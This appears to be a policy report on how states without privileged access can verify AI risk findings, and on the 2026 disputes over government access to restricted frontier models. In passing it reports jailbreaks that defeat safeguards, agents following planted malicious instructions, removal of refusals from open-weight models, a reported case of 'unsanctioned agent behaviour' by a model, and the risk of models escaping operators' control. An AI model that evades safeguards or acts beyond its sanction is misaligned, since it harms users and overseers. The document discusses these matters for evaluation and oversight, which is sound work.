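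Evaluators outside the leading powers could use their knowledge of local languages to directly challenge a leading power's finding. Dias warns that evaluators who test mainly in English, which less than a fifth of the world's population speaks, can miss security problems tied to language. India alone has 22 official languages. Suppose a developer, or the American centre, reports that a model refuses to help with cyber attacks after testing it mainly in English. A team in Chennai or Nairobi could make the same dangerous requests to the released model in Tamil or Kiswahili, through the interface that every customer uses, and see whether it still refuses. If it doesn't, the team has found a real weakness in the claim and should send the working prompts to the developer privately before publishing the result.

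The Indian and Kenyan programmes could do this kind of work soon, and it would make good use of money they already plan to spend on languages. They would need at least one specialist in each danger to choose the dangerous requests and judge the answers, and a government willing to publish. Dias lists fear of diplomatic backlash among the obstacles to testing in developing countries, and a ministry courting an American company's data centres may not want to embarrass the company.

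### The case for starting with local harms

The strongest argument for the subjects these states have chosen is that local harms are already happening and few outsiders will measure them. Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, points to hate speech and disinformation made or spread with AI, which have contributed to violence in Myanmar, Sudan and Ethiopia. Tests for toxic language designed in the West can miss the coded words that people there use. Deepfake detection tools do badly on the poor-quality, repeatedly edited video that circulates in many countries. In South-East Asia, criminal groups use AI for fraud. The UK AISI already tests cyber and biological dangers with far more money, so a small institute would add more by testing what nobody else does than by repeating that work.

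A government can also act on what it learns about local harms. A health ministry can refuse to buy a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice in Hausa, but it can do little about a finding that an unreleased American model might help a biologist make a weapon. Local tests also cost less. The practitioners Dias interviewed complained of scarce computing power, and using closed models through their paid interfaces can cost thousands of dollars, but a language test needs neither the hundred-million-token runs nor the safeguards-off version that a serious cyber test requires. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported that an Indian minister told a UN meeting on AI governance in July that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully. Language and bias tests are a cheap way to start closing those gaps.

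The objection is that catastrophic dangers cross borders. Criminals with a capable hacking model could attack a bank in Lagos as easily as one in Frankfurt, and the Nigerian bank may have weaker defences. India's armed forces are considering AI for tasks from payroll to targeting, and Chaudhuri argues that the company selling a system that may inform the use of force should not be the only one to vet it.

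Starting with local harms seems right for Kenya and for most states with no institute, as long as someone in government can also interpret a cyber evaluation. The case for it is much weaker in India, which has the engineers and chips to work on both local harms and cyber risks. Running the $5.5 million-a-year institute for five years would cost about 2.5% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

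## What can a state check without anyone's permission?

A team in Chennai or Nairobi can test a released model's refusals in Tamil or Kiswahili without anyone's permission. Without an agreement with a developer, it can also download open-weight models and run them on its own hardware, and re-analyse the reports that developers and institutes publish.

### Testing a warning on a model anyone can download

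The most capable models have mostly been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. A government that can't test a closed model today can wait until an open-weight model reaches the same level, then test whether a model that capable is as dangerous as claimed.

In April 2026 the UK AISI warned that Mythos could take over The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network, without human help. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave the same task to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts and completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Moonshot had scheduled the release of the model's weights for 27 July at the latest. From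 then on, any government with its own simulated network could test for itself whether an AI model can take one over, three to four months after the British warning.

This kind of test is better at confirming a warning than at refuting one. If the open model succeeds, the danger is real at that level of skill, but if it fails, it may be weaker than the closed model at that task. Claims about how one model behaves, such as that it deceives its testers, often don't hold for another, because behaviour depends on how the developer trained the model.

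The institute has to wait, but it then gets deeper access than Charnock and colleagues found any outsider had to a closed model. It can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and remove its refusals. CAISI did not remove refusals when it assessed GLM-5.2, so a smaller institute could add something new by removing them.

CAISI's procedure is easy to copy. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran them on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that its set-up worked. The runs are also cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at developers' advertised prices.

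Hardware is a bigger obstacle. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the compression CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the weights alone would fill about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The small institute's 32 rented chips could hold the model, but with little room to spare. Many states would also have to rent those chips abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found only 30 countries with public cloud regions offering such chips.

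### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four months on average. It compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

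The method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it plausibly matches the older closed model. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also warned that its own figure may be too low. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

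In July the UK AISI estimated that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate covers only cyber tasks and only two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release, so DeepSeek's lag on that task was longer than the estimated range. The institute did little to draw out the open models' full abilities, which would make the lag look slightly too long. It also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

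Most other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How far behind are open models?*, written by benchmark builders, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that poor hosting of open models by outside companies may inflate the gap on private benchmarks.

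High scores can also overstate an open model's abilities. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security firm Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in one test of finding vulnerabilities, and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of them. A state using this route will probably have to wait six to eight months.

### What the delay costs

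The UK AISI and Anthropic both estimated this year that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If so, the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the open model can, where L is the open model's lag in months. The last column adds two months for an institute to set up and run its tests.

| Lag | Estimate | Frontier's lead when the open model appears | Lead when the test is finished |
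|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, all subjects, May | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | Epoch AI, stricter method | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | UK AISI, upper end, cyber only | 3.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 times | 5.7 times |

These figures assume smooth progress, and task length is only a rough guide to danger. Still, by the time a ministry confirms a warning about eight-hour tasks in this way, closed models may already handle tasks of 22 to 45 hours.

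By the time a ministry can download a model, criminals can too, so testing downloadable models is a poor way to decide whether to prepare for a danger. Such tests are much more useful for judging whose warnings to believe. An institute could review the past year's findings and record which ones held up once an open model reached the same level. Its government would then have a reason to trust or doubt the next warning from the same source.

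### A leading power judges its rival's models

The US government has taken the open-weight route itself, with Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them, and the centre released a large one on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main claims:

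- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted for them.
- That model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that defeats safeguards), against 8% for the American models.
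- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI more cautiously called the results preliminary and said it was not claiming that any model was generally superior, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

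Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that CAISI had no evidence of backdoors or surveillance code in the weights and that the "adversary" label implied espionage. NIST's summary does not allege a backdoor, so the objection applies to Lutnick's framing and not to the measurements. A foreign ministry that heard only Lutnick would have learned something different from one that read the report.

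The later evaluations are easier to trust. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of the developer's scores. It also published favorable results that an office writing only propaganda would have left out. It found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it reported that no publicly available hijacking attack had worked on GLM-5.2.

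Britain came closest to repeating the American tests. Both governments' testers found GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's. The UK AISI reached that result with 70 narrow tasks of its own, although its tests on simulated networks put the model closer to Opus 4.5. But Britain is a close American ally, and the two governments' testers evaluated Kimi K3 together, so their agreement may not convince a government that distrusts Washington.

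In November the Israeli firm A Security tested newer Chinese models against five American ones on web applications it had built for the purpose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities, more than any American model in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic model, and it measured how well each model performed when running the firm's own hacking system, so it doesn't overturn CAISI's ranking.

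The claim about party narratives has also had some scrutiny, though from an American company, Vals AI. Its study, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese and other models and found mixed results. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered plainly that China violates human rights. The earlier claim was about a different company's model a year before, so both results could be right. Results can also vary by language. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

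Checking the 2025 jailbreak figures would be a good first exercise for a new institute. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a team could write its own malicious requests, try well-known jailbreaks and see whether its result is close to 94%.

### Testing through the public interface

A state can test a closed model through its public interface from the day of release, without waiting for a comparable open model. The results show what an ordinary customer can do with the model, which is often what a regulator or a bank needs to know.

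A state can't easily confirm an official finding about a model's full abilities. CAISI tested Mythos, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer filters switched off, but the public versions keep them on. If a ministry reran a public cyber benchmark on GPT-5.5 through the ordinary interface and got a lower score than CAISI's 70.5%, it could not tell whether CAISI had exaggerated or the filters had blocked some of the work.

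The developer can also monitor requests, ban an account that keeps asking for attack code, or change the model between two tests. A government can cut off access too, as Washington did with its order suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. CAISI avoided the Chinese companies' interfaces when it tested GLM-5.2 and warned that tests run through them might give different results.

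### Re-analysing what others publish

The third route needs only published documents, chiefly evaluation reports and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. One person can do useful work with them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used scores from a public ranking to calculate that GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months, and published the code so that anyone could rerun the calculation.

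A state can find discrepancies by comparing reports. In its July assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on the engine behind the Chrome browser. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same test. The difference may come from a change in the set-up, and it is too small to threaten the lead of Kimi K3, which scored 32%. But a foreign institute could fairly ask the two centres to explain it.

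Re-analysis works badly when a developer has chosen flattering tests for its report. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score that it reran for this purpose, so nothing suggests that the company made its numbers up. The lag grew to eight months because CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported. A careful reader could have rechecked every figure in DeepSeek's report and still underestimated the lag.

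The same problem applies to CAISI. Part of its case against V4 rests on PortBench, a software test it wrote and keeps private, where V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Other governments therefore can't repeat that test.

### What all three routes miss

An excluded state still can't examine a closed model before release, or test a version with the safeguards off even after release. Epoch's lag estimates leave out models that never reach the public, so they understate the distance to the true frontier.

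The state also learns nothing directly about internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, perhaps with wide access to its computers and before any outsider has seen it. That period matters a great deal if the danger is that a model might escape its operators' control. The state also cannot read the developer's records, such as failed tests, incident logs and results the company decided not to publish. Waiting for an open model solves none of these problems, because an open model has its own history and developer.

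### If governments restricted open models

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". Users would move to unmonitored copies and foreign providers, and poorer countries would depend even more on a few cloud companies. Gomes is mainly concerned with states' ability to use AI, but the argument also applies to their ability to check it. Without new open models, most governments would lose the only deep access they have to models near the frontier.

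The security argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. The UK AISI calls the release of highly cyber-capable models a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and Gomes concedes that safeguards are easy to remove. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Defenders benefit too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. But Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can.

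For models that can carry out serious attacks, the security argument for restricting open weights seems stronger, and excluded states have particular reason to take it seriously because their own networks are often poorly defended. A restriction would still deprive them of a check, a loss its advocates rarely consider. Governments could replace that check by giving the weights privately to qualified evaluators, but the evaluators would then need permission again.

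Beijing, rather than Washington, may decide whether the leading open models stay available. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* notes that the best American models are mostly closed and comparable Chinese ones mostly open. President Xi pledged support for open models in July, but *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts warned the same month that Beijing might soon change its rules as the models grew more capable. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world. A state that relies on testing open models should download each leading one as it appears, since a later ban would not affect copies it already holds.

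## What happened when other governments sought access to restricted models in 2026?

In 2026 several governments learned how quickly a developer or its home government can cut off a foreign tester's access to a closed model. Nearly all the disputes concerned Anthropic's Mythos models.

### April: Britain tests Mythos while the rest of Europe asks about it

In April, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of putting Claude Mythos Preview on general release. Members of the programme use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic chose the members itself. They were 12 large American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 organisations it did not name.

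Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the record that the UK AISI got access to Claude Mythos as an evaluator. Other European governments fared worse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The EU's AI Office had regular contact with Anthropic, but Brussels did not say whether that covered Mythos.

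The Decoder argues that the EU had nobody who could work with Anthropic at the same technical level as the British institute. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but its pay scales were rigid and hiring took months. The Decoder doubts that Anthropic was avoiding European regulation, because the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the law also played a part. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put Mythos on the European market.

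### 2 June: access for defenders

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Goel, in *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, relays a Financial Times report that India was among the countries. Anthropic announced the totals, but the list of countries comes from unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper. They named 14: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight in Western Europe. None is in Africa or Latin America. The same people said ENISA had also joined.

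This access was for finding flaws in software, and it gave governments little help in judging how dangerous Mythos was. If the payments network SWIFT, one of the new members, ran the model on its own code and found forty flaws, it would know what to fix. But it would not learn what an evaluator would test, such as whether a criminal could use Mythos to take over a hospital's network, how Mythos compares with last year's models, or how easily someone could defeat its safeguards.

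Defenders do get some evidence of what the model can do. An engineer who sees it find a bug that human auditors have missed for years has good reason to believe Anthropic's warning, and a government could collect such reports from its own companies. But each company sees only its own code and has no baseline for comparison. Samsung's use of Mythos did not give South Korea's safety institute a way to test the model.

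Anthropic's selection rule also explains why testing institutes were missing. Anthropic said that a successful attack on each member's code "could be catastrophic", and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small evaluation institute would not qualify on those grounds, but Anthropic listed safety-testing organisations among those it would prioritise in later rounds. None of the members Goel names is Indian, so it is unclear whether India's access went to a public body or a private company.

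### 12 June: Washington bars foreigners

In June Anthropic also launched a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Britain kept its privileged position. A minister said in the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both versions before release.

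On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune about seven hours after the letter arrived. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

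The order is well documented. Anthropic published an account of it the same day, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The reasons for the order are less clear. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the official justification as concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable.

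If so, the government had a serious reason to act. Because Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards might reach abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. The UK AISI had already seen an earlier version of Mythos take over a simulated corporate network. Officials who hear of a jailbreak can't know how far it will spread, so they have good reason to stop access first and study the method afterwards. Congress had not written a procedure for recalling an unsafe model, and export controls worked within hours. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, added that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

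Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this account, having filed to sell shares to the public on 1 June. But a ban based on nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same method. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

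The claim that Fable's safeguards had a dangerous hole was a risk finding that other governments could, unusually, have checked. Fable was on public sale, so any competent institute could have tried to jailbreak it through the ordinary interface. The order prevented this until Fable returned on 1 July. Britain had its own evidence because the UK AISI had attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch. Other governments had to decide whether to believe the American government, which had disclosed no evidence, or a company defending its product.

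### Who lost access, and who got it back

The order named only the two new versions. Some early testers of the older Mythos Preview, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA lost its access. If it joined on 2 June, as the Financial Times' sources said, it had been a member for ten days when the order arrived. Few public agencies could set up a secure process for handling newly found software flaws in that time, let alone use it.

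The European Commission objected, reportedly warning that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. The fullest account is second-hand, in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's Russian retelling of a Financial Times story.

National institutes made a more modest request, for earlier access to US government information. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the news service MLex that the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts abroad. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, Yoo (2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the relevant information before Washington took any similar action. That information would at least have let them assess the American case critically.

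US organisations regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted US organisations, more than 100 of them according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls completely, but this did not automatically restore access for Glasswing's international partners. When Anthropic announced the change, it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to them.

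According to IT Pro, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access as part of the settlement. Washington therefore had better access to Anthropic's models than before the dispute, while foreign partners were still waiting. OpenAI made changes too, limiting public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

In August five Democratic senators criticised the episode in a US Senate letter (2026) to the administration. They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but complained that companies and allies could not predict when Washington would cut off a model, and would turn to Chinese models instead. They asked how the government would avoid disrupting allies' access, and whether independent experts could help set the benchmarks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s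 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also called the administration's approach volatile.

### September: Britain loses its place

According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. It was the first time the company had left the UK AISI out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the exclusion in a letter, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

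The reason is less certain. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, but had no confirmation. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, which suggests the government had some say. Yet OpenAI let the UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week. Either Anthropic made the decision itself, or the government had not yet made the same request to OpenAI.

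On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment. The request very probably happened, because the sources, though all unnamed, include officials of both governments, and the American official defended the request instead of denying it.

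According to the American official, the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. That is a reasonable aim, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most valuable to whoever uses it first, and every additional tester is another place its findings could leak from. The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". But the UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their public release or limited launch, so if the Americans went first each time, they left the British enough time to do their own tests.

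How long the American review takes therefore matters more than who goes first. An ally that waits three days loses very little, but one that waits until the day of release loses its pre-deployment access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. The institute could test those models like any other customer, but too late for its findings to change them before release.

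The UK AISI was as skilled in September as it had been in April, but the strengths that had won it access did not protect it once the developers' own government objected.

### October and November: access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

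Narayan, the British minister, also confirmed that month that the UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is the best evidence that access had returned, but he named no other model, and the reported request had not mentioned Google. His statement does not establish whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quoted him cautioning that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

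By mid-November the restored access seemed to be holding. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote that the institute had regained access after 17 days but could no longer take it for granted. The 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, so the exact length of the restriction is not publicly known. The gap was at least 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that doesn't need early access, such as its free testing software and research on verification.

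### Who could end access, and how fast

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Ground given | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Limit Mythos Preview to chosen organisations | Anthropic | Risk of cyber attacks | In force from the start | On record |
| 2 June | Extend Glasswing to more than 15 countries | Anthropic | Harm if a member were hacked | About two months after the first launch | Totals on record; countries from unnamed sources |
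| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | National security, apparently a jailbreak | Hours | On record |
| 26 and 30 June | Restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, then lift the controls | US Commerce Department | Settlement with Anthropic | 14 and 18 days | On record |
| 1 September | Keep Mythos 5.1 inside the United States | Anthropic, perhaps at Washington's request | None in public | In force from launch | Exclusion on record; motive unconfirmed |
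| By 24 September | Hold new models back from the UK AISI | White House, by request | Securing US systems first | Unknown | Unnamed US and British officials |
| By 11 October | Drop the request | White House | None in public | About 17 days | Press report; minister confirmed testing |

An institute with agreements at several companies can keep working if one of them refuses access. While Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI, for example, OpenAI was still sharing Astra. But a government can stop all the companies based in its country from sharing models at once. All of Britain's agreements were with American companies or their subsidiaries, so having several offered little protection against a US government restriction.

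Only the June order had legal force, but it was also the easiest to contest because it had a date, a text and a legal basis. Anthropic could dispute it, and senators could demand an explanation. The September request was informal, but Anthropic appears to have complied. After June the company knew that Washington could shut down its best models within hours, so it had a strong reason to agree. Britain had no published order to challenge and no end date to plan around. Whether any law, treaty or contract could have given the UK AISI a right to the models is a separate question.

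Dependence on two parties' goodwill could also affect what an institute publishes. Over the summer the UK AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and in September Anthropic excluded the institute from testing the next version. Nothing suggests that the publication led to the exclusion, which applied to every organisation outside the United States. But a newer institute with a single agreement and a nervous ministry might hesitate to publish something similar.

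## Could access for outside evaluators be guaranteed?

When the UK AISI lost access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026, it had no legally enforceable right to that access. An evaluator might get more secure access through a voluntary agreement with better terms, a condition in a purchase contract, a law on what companies may sell, a promise by the developer's home state, or a treaty.

The June order is a useful test for all five. If the home state told a developer on a Friday evening to cut off every foreign national, would the evaluator still have the model on Saturday, and if not, what could it do on Monday? Greenberg Traurig warned that an order like June's can also cover indirect use, such as through software that passes requests on to the model. So a foreign institute probably couldn't avoid such an order by asking an American partner to run its tests.

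### Agreements and purchase contracts

A voluntary agreement binds only the developer that signs it, and the developer chooses whom to sign with. The American institute also began with voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, and it ran its first published test jointly with the British institute. A better agreement could fix the number of testing days, require notice before access ends, and let the evaluator say publicly when a developer refuses. But no clause can make a company disobey its own government, so if that government orders access cut off, the evaluator loses the model and can only complain afterwards.

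A government that buys AI can make testing a condition of the sale. For example, a ministry licensing a chatbot for its civil servants could require the seller to give the national institute a version without safeguards before each major update. If the seller refused, the ministry could withhold payment, cancel the contract or sue. Any government buying AI can do this without passing a law, but it will learn only about models the company is willing to sell.

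The order would end this access along with the service. But the contract can include terms for this, such as a refund and the immediate handover of all logs and results. The institute could then keep re-analysing its data after losing the model.

### The EU's power to evaluate

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying if documents haven't settled the question. The Commission can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever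 is higher.

Few other states have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. None of the 19 places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample lack the power to act on their findings. This may change, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

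Article 92 is a weak basis for pre-deployment access because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The article also gives the power to the Commission alone, so a national institute can't invoke it, even inside the EU. But the Act's criteria for independent experts are expertise, independence from AI developers and diligence, with no mention of nationality, so the Commission could appoint a Kenyan or Brazilian specialist.

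How well Article 92 protects access depends on how Washington intervenes. An order like June's takes the model off the European market, which leaves the Commission little to enforce. An informal request, like the White House's in September, has no legal force, and a developer that followed it by refusing to let the Commission test a model still sold in Europe would risk a large fine. The Commission would still have to be willing to act. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

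### Binding the home state

An instrument that binds only the company gives way when the company's government intervenes. The alternative is to bind the government.

A home state could promise not to block testing by certain institutes. A statement at a summit would give little assurance, but the United States could write an exemption into its export rules, which already contain standing exceptions for some sales to allies. An administration would then have to withdraw the exemption openly. To help in a case like September's, the promise would also have to cover informal requests and limit how long American agencies may test alone, perhaps to a week. Allowing that week would respect Washington's stated aim of securing its own systems first. Britain could plausibly get such a promise, but Kenya would find it much harder.

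A treaty could give access to every state that ratified it, and would oblige home states to pass laws binding their developers. A state that lost access could go to arbitration or suspend its own obligations. The main weakness is the security exception that leading powers would probably demand. For example, the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests, and Washington cited national security in June.

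Excluded states might also have little say in the text. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, and Schwab and colleagues found that none was African.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What the evaluator gets | Enforcement | Who could join | After an order like June's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | One developer | Whatever the developer offers | Publicity | Evaluators the developer picks | Access ends |
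| Purchase contract | The seller | Tests named in the contract | Non-payment, cancellation, lawsuit | Any government that buys | Access ends; buyer keeps its data and can recover money |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers with models on the EU market | Interface access, possibly source code | Fines, removal from the market | The Commission and its experts | Access probably ends; stronger against informal requests |
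| Home-state promise | The home government | Freedom from blocking | Publicity, or courts if written into law | States the government names | Access continues if the government keeps its word |
| Treaty | Home states that ratify | Access on agreed terms | Arbitration, countermeasures | Any state that ratifies | Access continues unless a security exception applies |

### The evaluators already inside

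In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies have begun to do so through voluntary agreements.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers.

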